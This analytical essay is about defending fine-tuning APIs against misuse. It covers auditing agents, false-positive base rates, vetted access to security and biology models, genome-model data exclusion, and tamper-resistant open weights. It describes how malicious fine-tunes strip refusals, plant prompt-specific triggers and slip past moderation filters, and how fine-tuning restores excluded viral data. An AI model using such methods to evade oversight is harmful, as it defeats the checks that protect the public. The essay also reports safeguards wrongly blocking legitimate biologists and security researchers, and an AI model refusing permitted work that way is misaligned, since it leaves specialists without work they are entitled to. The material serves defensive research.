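Some rules concern what customers do with the fine-tuned model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the model weights the company makes available, prohibits helping to create biological or chemical weapons and removing a model's safeguards to produce forbidden content. Because the clause on safeguards depends on the purpose, it seems to leave room for a poison centre that wants fewer refusals. Another clause bans fully automated decisions that affect a person's rights, including decisions about insurance. An insurer could use a model covered by the policy to sort letters, but not to settle claims without a person involved.

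### Judging the whole job

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that providers can't reliably prevent misuse by judging training examples or the model's later responses one at a time. The harm can come from many examples together, as with the harmless lists that weakened Llama's refusals, so providers would have to look for it in the whole dataset or in the trained model.

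Testing just the model isn't enough either, because some harmful fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour only for particular kinds of prompt. The model still refuses standard test questions. A tester who has also read the training data has a better idea of what to ask.

### An auditor with access to the data and both models

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) automates this kind of test. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, acts as the auditor and receives the training dataset, the fine-tuned model and the original model. It can read single examples, get summaries of the whole dataset, put the same question to both models, run code, and measure how often a model complies with 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt those requests to patterns it notices in the data. It investigates until it has enough evidence to give the fine-tuning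 job a risk score from 0 to 10.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original matters because a skilled auditor can get almost any model to misbehave, and the provider wants to know whether fine-tuning made that easier.

The test set contained eight malicious fine-tunes, reproduced from published attacks, and five benign ones. Egler and colleagues made them from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and report that the malicious ones got past the existing defences. Some malicious models behaved harmfully only under certain prompts, and one was trained on a few bad examples mixed into a large harmless file. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, more than 1,400 audits in total. The table shows how often audits caught the malicious models at cut-offs that allow different rates of false positives, meaning audits that wrongly flag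 a benign model.

| What the auditor could use | Caught at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, both models and adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Dataset and both models, ten auditors reporting to an eleventh | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

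Adapted requests made the biggest difference at low false-positive rates, as one would expect if the dataset indicates what the model has learned. With all the tools, the auditor caught every kind of attack at least sometimes and often correctly explained how the attack worked.

An ordinary content filter did much worse. When Egler and colleagues ran the attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation system, it flagged nothing in most of them. They had built two of the datasets from HelpSteer, a public collection of helpful answers, and the filter flagged 10.75% of the HelpSteer examples, including a passage about death being "a funny thing". In the diluted dataset, it missed every bad example and flagged harmless ones. Such a filter would presumably flag life-insurance letters too, though a provider that requires a minimum severity would let many of them through.

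An audit of the data and both models took about 24 turns and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. Using the full set of tools costs more, and a panel of eleven auditors would cost at least $11. At $11, the panel would cost less than a tenth as much as the fine-tuning, so a provider could afford to audit every customer.

The evidence covers only supervised fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the correct responses. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, so the dataset may contain no responses to read, and an auditor would have to examine the grader instead. Microsoft and Amazon are expanding their reinforcement fine-tuning services.

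### Why most flags would be wrong

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most of the jobs an auditor flags can be legitimate when malicious jobs are rare. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs and 10 are malicious, an auditor that catches 56.2% of malicious jobs finds about 6. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. About 5% of the roughly 106 flags are correct.

Written generally, the share of flags that are correct is

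$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of jobs that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. With $\pi = 0.001$, $d = 0.562$ and $f = 0.01$, this gives 0.053.

The result depends heavily on $\pi$, which providers don't publish and may not know. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, 36% of flags would be correct, but if only one were, fewer than 1% would be. Better detection would help little, since even if the auditor caught all 10 malicious jobs, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags from 5% to 36%.

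OpenAI reported that thousands of organizations trained hundreds of thousands of models after it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Screening with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 legitimate jobs.

### Five harmless models

The 1% rate rests on very little evidence. Egler and colleagues ran 100 audits of benign models with all the tools, so a 1% rate means one audit went wrong. Raising the cut-off enough to avoid that error lowers detection from 56.2% to 6.2%, as the table shows. They also chose the cut-off using the same audits they used to measure the error rate, so it might perform worse on new jobs.

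Even if the 100 audits were independent, one error among them would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.4% for the true error rate. At 5.4%, the provider in the example would wrongly flag about 540 legitimate customers, and only 1% of its flags would be correct.

The audits weren't independent, because they covered five models 20 times each. Repeating an audit shows how much the auditor's verdict varies on the same job, but reveals little about other kinds of jobs. Even if an auditor cleared five legitimate jobs picked at random, it could still wrongly flag as many as 45% of legitimate jobs, at the same level of confidence. Five models are too few for a provider to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 10%.

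These five datasets also weren't a random sample, because Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases. Two came from Alpaca and HelpSteer, and the others were a dataset linking proteins to diseases, a collection in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. A typical insurer may therefore face a risk lower than 1%. A biologist may face a much higher one, since the protein dataset received high risk scores after the auditor classified its contents as false medical information.

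Average retained customization is a poor measure of how individual customers fare. If a service blocks 1% of legitimate jobs and leaves the rest untouched, the average is 0.99, but retained customization is zero for each blocked customer. Those customers are probably concentrated in a few fields, such as medicine and security.

Some of the wrongful flags had a real basis, because a customer who means no harm can still produce a model that refuses less reliably. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its responses were neither very helpful nor coherent, and training on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. Egler and colleagues accept that an auditor may disrupt legitimate users in these cases. Providers would harm these users less by adding refusals and retraining the model than by closing the account.

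### What a wrongful flag costs a customer

The training fee is probably the smallest part of what a customer loses when a fine-tuning job fails a safety check. Microsoft doesn't charge for such jobs, but the customer has already paid for the data and may have planned a product around the model.

Two threads on OpenAI's forum describe customers' experiences with these checks, though they don't establish how common such experiences are. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to write step-by-step plans for analysing data. A model trained on an earlier dataset had passed OpenAI's safety tests, but a new one trained with the same data and settings failed. The reply announced an update to prevent this and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer insisted that a rejected file contained nothing OpenAI forbids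 and complained that nobody had explained the block. Another comment there objected to spending time and money on a dataset only to have it blocked a month later.

Unpredictability is itself a problem, because a business can't plan around a check that changes without notice. An explanation would help, but the messages give only categories of harm, not the examples that caused the failure. Microsoft's sample message lists the types of harm and asks the customer to fix the data and try again. That works for a shop whose customer reviews contain a few slurs, but a crisis helpline whose file fails for self-harm can comply only by removing the conversations it wanted the model to learn from.

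### Adding a human reviewer

A provider could have a person review each flagged job and make the decision. Suppose reviewers correctly clear 95% of the legitimate jobs they see and confirm 90% of the malicious ones. These assumed rates show how review would change the results for the same 10,000 jobs.

| Process | Jobs that people review | Malicious jobs blocked | Legitimate jobs blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
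|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone, 1% false positives | 0 | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| Auditor at 1%, then a reviewer | 106 | 5.1 | 5 | 50% |
| Auditor at 5%, then a reviewer | 506 | 5.4 | 25 | 18% |

Review reduces the number of wrongly blocked customers from 100 to 5. At an hour per reviewed job, it takes 106 hours, or about 21 for each malicious job blocked. That seems manageable for a business running 10,000 jobs. The other 95 legitimate customers still wait for a decision, but a short delay harms them much less than a rejection.

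Reviewers can't catch the four or five malicious jobs that the auditor never flags, and flagging more jobs for review helps little. As the last row shows, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% adds 400 reviews but increases detection only from 56.2% to 60.1%, which is less than half a malicious job more on average. A provider would do better to improve the auditor or monitor how customers use the models it has approved.

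Human review also conflicts with privacy promises. Microsoft runs its checks in private workspaces and keeps only the verdict, so a reviewer investigating a failed job would need new access to the customer's data. AWS promises that customers' data never leaves its secure environment. That wouldn't rule out an Amazon employee reading the data there, but a hospital might not allow any outsider to see its records. A provider could instead ask such a customer to explain the purpose of the job and show that it is a hospital. Asking before the job starts would amount to vetting specialists.

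## Fields where legitimate work needs hazardous knowledge

In some fields, a provider has to rely mostly on vetting specialists rather than checking their data. A vaccine laboratory and a group building a biological weapon may both want to know how a virus infects cells. If they fine-tuned the same model on the same papers, the gradients would be identical, so no filter, projection or trap could distinguish between them.

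Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, vaccine makers have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

### The same file from two customers

A provider that reads a customer's file $x$ wants to know the odds that the customer is malicious. By Bayes' rule, these are

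$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{malicious})}{P(x\mid\text{legitimate})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is again the share of malicious customers. Reading the file affects only the first fraction on the right. If both kinds of customer are equally likely to submit the file, that fraction is 1 and the provider has learned nothing. Suppose one virology customer in 1,000 is malicious. The provider can accept them all, or it can turn away 999 legitimate customers to stop one attacker.

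Real customers' files would usually differ somewhat from an attacker's. A vaccine laboratory's files, for example, might contain more immunology. But an attacker can imitate a legitimate file, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

Checking the customer lowers $\pi$ instead. Suppose a credential check passes 90% of legitimate customers and 5% of malicious ones. The odds that an accepted customer is malicious fall by a factor of 18, to about one in 18,000. The check also turns away about 100 of the 999 legitimate customers. These rates are invented, and no provider has published real ones.

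The argument applies only to the core of a field. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it redirected almost all biology queries to a less capable model. In August it rewrote the rules for its classifier, a small model that flags requests, and retrained it. Biology queries were then redirected about 85% less often. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results could have been separated from weapons work from the start. Anthropic still redirected queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because it considers these fields useful for both good and harm.

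Providers accept many false alarms in these fields because they can't rule out the worst case. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Vaccines and genome models

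Genome models learn from DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute and its partners, trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

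Some laboratories need the viral data missing from a genome model's original training. GenSLM, an earlier genome model, was fine-tuned on 1.5 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes to follow the virus's evolution and its variants of concern. *GENERator* (2025), which presents a model trained only on eukaryotic genomes, suggests continuing the model's pretraining on viruses together with their hosts' genomes. The reasons for leaving viruses out and for proposing to add them are both scientific.

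*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the exclusion in Evo 2 survives fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter version. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on one GPU, the model's perplexity (lower is better) on a viral species held out of the fine-tuning data fell to about its level on harmless sequences from pretraining.

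The recovery spread much less to more distant relatives. In one test, perplexity on a held-out genus, the next larger grouping, fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps but stayed above the harmless level. In another test, it had not fallen significantly after 2,000 steps.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model could rank mutations by their measured effect on a virus, since accurate sequence prediction doesn't guarantee that ability. The model's average correlation with the measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. That brought it close to ESM 2, a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out viruses. Even without fine-tuning, the researchers reached a correlation of 0.159 using Evo 2's activations, so some of the information was present despite the filter.

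These numbers are evidence that the exclusion is weak, but also that there was little to recover. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei and colleagues call it modest and say that their findings don't show a real-world threat. ESM 2 is also a different kind of model, so we can't infer from the comparison how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had included the viruses.

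Filtering still did much worse here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where a filtered language model withstood 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Scientists share viral genomes, so attackers don't face the shortage of good data that O'Brien and colleagues expected to limit them. Wei and colleagues collected more than ten million distinct sequences from a public repository.

A model can't recite sequences that were excluded from its training data. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes 304 runs that tested whether prompting can get Evo 2 to reproduce its training sequences. The paper also cites a separate study by Black and colleagues of how well data exclusion in open genome models survives adversarial fine-tuning.

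A vaccine laboratory can add the sequences missing because of the exclusion with some extra time and computation, since the weights remain trainable. Several other protections would hinder the laboratory much more if a developer applied them to a model the laboratory needed. SpecDef would stop the fine-tuning altogether. A language model with TAR's biosecurity safeguard would resist learning from the laboratory's papers, and a collapse trap might ruin the model. An adapter-only rule would make it harder to teach a large body of virology. Gradient projection would probably let the laboratory teach new facts, but the model might then refuse to discuss them.

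### Security specialists and attack knowledge

To fix a flaw in a program, a defender has to find it, which is also an attacker's first step. Jacobs, in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, reports that about 150 organizations received an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model from April 2026 and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) points out that defenders also need to know whether an intruder could exploit a weakness and which systems are at risk.

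Foundation-Sec-8B is an example of legitimate customization for cybersecurity. Researchers at Cisco continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B on about 5.1 billion tokens of selected security text. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports that the model matches Llama-3.1-70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters, on security tasks. Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) reports no loss of general ability. Its *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) reports that a later conversational version beat GPT-4o-mini at matching vulnerabilities to their underlying causes. Cisco released both versions publicly.

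Cisco's training text was about 17 times as long as the text in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack. A developer who filtered security material out of pretraining would therefore have to expect honest companies to put it back using more text than the attackers in that test did. Once one of those companies published its model, as Cisco did, attackers could get the restored knowledge by downloading the model, without training anything.

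Cisco started from a base model with no refusal training, so protections for refusals would not have affected its customization. TAR's cybersecurity safeguard and SpecDef would probably have prevented the customization. An adapter-only rule would have weakened it, because the team was teaching the model from raw text.

Other security teams start from models that refuse harmful requests, and their fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* cites evidence from the CyberLLMInstruct project that training on security data changes a model's safety as well as its abilities. Gradient projection would limit that damage, but it would also make the model somewhat less useful to a team that wants help with malware. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) claims strong safety for the reasoning version of Cisco's Foundation-Sec when used with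 suitable system prompts and guardrails, but these are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out.

### Content moderation

A forum operator who wants a model to label messages as harassing, threatening or acceptable needs a training file full of abusive messages. A service that screens text for hate and violence, as Microsoft's does, would probably reject the file.

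Yet most moderation work is easier to separate from misuse than virology is. In the operator's training file, the abusive message is the prompt and the response is a label. Training software computes the error on the response, so the model learns to label abusive messages and gets no practice writing them. An attacker's file would put the abuse in the response, so the gradients should differ between the two files even when the abusive sentences are the same. This is an inference from how training works, as none of the gradient experiments described earlier included a moderation file.

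BeaverTails supplied harmful examples for several of the attacks in earlier sections, but it labels its answers as safe or unsafe partly so that people can train moderation models on them.

Methods based on activations would work badly for the operator. Huang and colleagues' gate would block the examples a moderation model most needs to learn from, and GuardSpace would keep a moderation adapter from changing how the model processes abusive messages. Gradient projection would work better, since it should remove little from a gradient that only trains the model to output labels. Collapse traps also seem less dangerous here than in virology, because their harmful samples consist of harmful answers, which the operator isn't training the model to give.

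A moderation team may want a model to write realistic examples of rare kinds of harassment, because few real ones exist. The file used to train that model would look like a harasser's. Anthropic built new training data for its biology classifier from a written set of rules. A team doing the same for harassment would need a person or a model that would write the messages.

Forum operators can also usually fine-tune an older, unprotected open model, because a moderation classifier can be small. Vaccine researchers often lack this option.

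### One model at two safeguard levels

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards redirect some work to less capable Opus models. This applies to life-sciences research, penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted people and organizations. Members of the Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, can use it for professional research while its other safeguards stay in place.

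These safeguards act on requests and don't change the weights, so Anthropic can adjust them without retraining the main model. It now lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, and it expects the cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt sessions in its coding tool about 60% less often. But Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) that the classifiers will still block some harmless uses, because the model's greater abilities called for a wider safety margin.

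The safeguards slightly reduce performance for general users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably reduced Fable's scores, since weaker models completed some of the tasks.

Specialists lose much more to safeguards than averages suggest. When Fable 5 launched in June, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). For biologists, they triggered on nearly every query. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests also stopped some users' sessions partway through a task.

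Vetted access of this kind lets a laboratory prompt a stronger model, which may be more useful to it than fine-tuning a weaker one. But such access isn't customization, and Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning of the restricted model in either announcement.

### Daybreak

In May 2026 OpenAI announced Daybreak, a security programme that extends its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. That scheme already had hundreds of organizations and "thousands of individual defenders", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*. In August OpenAI divided access into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models with adjusted safeguards for work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users who test whether attacks work.

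TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's figures, which TechRadar couldn't verify, for how often each option complies with a set of security requests.

| Model or access level | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialized model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

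TechRadar describes these as the usual requests of people who analyse code and look for vulnerabilities. If so, Blue would be almost useless to them, yet OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most defenders. The test therefore more likely consists of the riskier requests that Red is meant for. Either way, a defender whose work includes the tested requests gets nearly all the benefit from Red.

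OpenAI customized GPT-5.6-Cyber itself and rents it to approved users. It trained the model on specialized security tasks, and partly to refuse less. A security company whose needs match that training loses little by not fine-tuning. A company that wants a model for unusual industrial equipment can adapt it only through prompts. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* also notes that such releases, however capable, give the public nothing to reuse.

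### What vetting can miss

A provider can check where someone works more easily than what they intend. Vetting should work best against lone attackers, who have no laboratory affiliation. It is weakest against state weapons programmes, which can put forward real scientists who have a plausible project. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain such programmes. That may be one reason Anthropic expands access country by country, but nationality is only a crude indicator of what someone intends.

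A vetted user can also lose control of an account or pass on what the model produces. A provider that hosts the model can respond by closing the account, but one that has given the customer the weights can't take them back. Vetting therefore suits hosted models. Vetting users of an open-weight model requires something like the secret mask from Private Mask Pre-Training, which could also leak.

Vetted users usually have to accept monitoring too, which a hospital may resist. Anthropic plans to let companies keep the stored data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. It expects to introduce this in phases starting in autumn 2026.

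### Who is left out

Mythos 5.1 is available only to some US organizations so far. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Until then, a vaccine laboratory in Brazil or Kenya gets the Opus models for the same research question, regardless of its credentials.

Most known members of these programmes are large companies. Infosecurity Magazine names Cisco, Cloudflare, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase among the members of OpenAI's scheme. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, three of Daybreak's launch partners also belonged to Project Glasswing, the group through which Anthropic first shared Mythos. Named members aren't a fair sample, because companies publicize their best-known customers. OpenAI's scheme also includes thousands of individual defenders, which suggests that it reaches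 much further than the list.

Small organizations can benefit from security models without having access to them. In August OpenAI expanded a partner programme under which 16 named companies, including IBM, KPMG and Sophos, use its security models on behalf of clients. According to Help Net Security, the clients receive the findings but not the models. A hospital without a security team may prefer this arrangement, but an independent researcher who looks for flaws in free software has no client relationship to enter and may have no employer to vouch for her.

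Money is now a smaller obstacle. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services, in the United States and abroad. The subsidy helps a water utility in a poor country more than a graduate student, whose work OpenAI might not count as protecting an essential service.

People outside these programmes can still download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, and small security firms can start from a specialized one, Foundation-Sec-8B. Protections that block fine-tuning would therefore hurt them most. A bank with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber would lose little if the next open model were hard to fine-tune on security text, but a small firm might have no other model it could adapt.

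## Whether protected open models can compete with unprotected ones

People outside the vetted-access programmes depend on developers who publish weights, and they have many models to choose from. A developer who protects a model has to persuade them to pick it over a similar one they can fine-tune freely.

### What protection costs and what it saves

If two developers release similar models and only one adds a protection, that developer's customers may start with a weaker model, as with TAR, or gain less from fine-tuning, as with Private Mask Pre-Training. The protected model may also be larger, since SpecDef more than doubled the size of a small model when applied to every layer. Standard tools may not work, because Huang and colleagues' gate needs training software that applies its blocking rule. The developer also needs more computation, although CTRAP's longer safety training happens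 only once.

In return, customers whose models still refuse harmful requests should have fewer failures to explain, less testing to do and perhaps less legal risk. The developer also protects its reputation, because, as Wang and colleagues point out in proposing Private Mask Pre-Training, people may still associate a model with its original developer after someone else has retrained it on harmful data.

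But if a protection stops an attacker, most of the benefit goes to the potential victims, who pay neither the developer nor her customers.

### A break-even example

Suppose an insurer sorts 100,000 letters a year and each misrouted letter costs $2 to fix, so one percentage point of accuracy is worth $2,000 a year. Fine-tuning raises the unprotected model's accuracy from 50% to 90%. The insurer also uses the model to answer customers, and the loss of refusals creates a 5% chance each year of an incident costing $200,000. A protected model lowers that chance to 1%. All these figures are invented.

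| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Yearly cost of errors | Expected cost of incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 50% | 90% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Protected, keeps 80% of the gain | 50% | 82% | $36,000 | $2,000 | $38,000 |
| Protected, keeps 90% of the gain | 50% | 86% | $28,000 | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Protected, keeps the whole gain but starts 5 points lower | 45% | 85% | $30,000 | $2,000 | $32,000 |
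| Unprotected, with refusals repaired after fine-tuning | 50% | 90% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |

The protected model breaks even when retained customization is 0.9. In general, the break-even value is

$$r^* = 1 - \frac{B - v s}{v G}$$

where $B$ is the yearly saving from fewer incidents ($8,000), $v$ the value of one point ($2,000), $s$ the number of points the model loses before fine-tuning and $G$ the unprotected model's gain (40 points). If the protected model starts one point lower, $r^*$ rises to 0.925. At five points lower it is 1.025, so the insurer would lose money even if fine-tuning worked perfectly.

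The last row is the hardest for a protected model to beat. If the short repair that Guo and colleagues tested works as well as the protection, the insurer can get both accuracy and safety for almost nothing. Protection is more attractive to customers who won't test or repair their models, or who face much larger losses. At $2 million per incident, $B$ would be $80,000, and the insurer would do better with the protected model than with an unrepaired one, even if it gained almost nothing from fine-tuning the protected model.

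### The open models of late 2026

A protected model has strong unprotected rivals. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives an October 2025 estimate of about three months, and a later estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

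Newer estimates vary with the benchmark. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, put the lag at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

The gap may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. It suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation (training a model on a competitor's outputs). The nine-month figure is a projection, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly lowered the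 Chinese models' standing.

Many customers already build on open models. More than 170,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* shows about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 within a month of its release. A developer who makes fine-tuning harder gives up a large part of what attracts people to open models.

### Has a major developer released tamper-resistant weights?

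Protected open models apparently can't compete with unprotected ones, at least among language models. Developers would probably advertise protection against harmful fine-tuning, but the major releases of late 2026 don't seem to include it. Mistral, for example, promotes the safety of its trillion-parameter Large 4. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the company reports that the model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three tests, the highest rate among open models. It also warns that customers who run the model themselves don't get the safeguards on its own service and need to add their own. The refusal rate describes the model as supplied, and fine-tuning could lower it.

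Few developers have reported how their models behave after tampering. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had evaluated their models with safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither its methods nor its results.

Developers may also doubt that the protections work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

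### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A developer can instead test how dangerous a model becomes when someone tries to make it as harmful as possible, and release it unprotected if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve a finished model but couldn't build one as good from scratch. Playing that attacker, they removed an open model's refusals, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking-competition exercises. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few attackers could match.

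They judged the results against two standards. The absolute standard was OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. For reference, they used a version of o3, an OpenAI model below that level, that doesn't refuse. The marginal standard was whether gpt-oss added much to what people could already do with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking.

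Fine-tuning easily cut the model's refusal rate for unsafe prompts to nearly zero and preserved its general ability. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other internal tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

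Cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that specialized training didn't fix.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly so. OpenAI released the weights, and customers kept the full benefit of fine-tuning.

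The study also tested a mild form of filtered pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which hadn't had the same reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The filter therefore seems to have barely reduced the model's usefulness to biologists, but also to have provided little protection. Casper and colleagues compare this with the stronger results in *Deep Ignorance* and suggest that a filter's details matter a great deal.

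Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too low. Their training data was small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

The finding applies only to gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147.3 for o3. By April 2026 an open model, Kimi K2.6, had reached 151.6. The index measures general ability, not hazardous knowledge, but a developer releasing a model at that level can't rely on gpt-oss's passing result. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach the High level, and that safe releases would then probably need new approaches, such as methods to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

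### One protected release among many

Once a model fails such a test, its developer can withhold the weights or protect them. The usual objection to protecting them is that attackers will use another model. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo are 84 days apart. If Moonshot had made Kimi impossible to misuse and Ergo had been unprotected, an attacker who switched to Ergo would have lost at most about 84 days of progress in general ability.

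That objection is strong when several open models are similarly capable. It is weaker for a model far ahead of the others, because its release would give attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Even then, protection only helps until an unprotected model catches up.

The objection can also justify too much. If each developer releases a model two points better than the last and calls the added risk small, five releases add ten points even though no single release seemed risky. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend weighing absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

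Protection against accidents is useful regardless of what other developers do. If a popular model kept its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, the many models that honest customers derive from it would be safer, even if an attacker could still download an unprotected rival. The number of copies can be large, as Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

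### What EU law rewards

If customers won't pay for protection, the law could still give developers a reason to add it. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest treating a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

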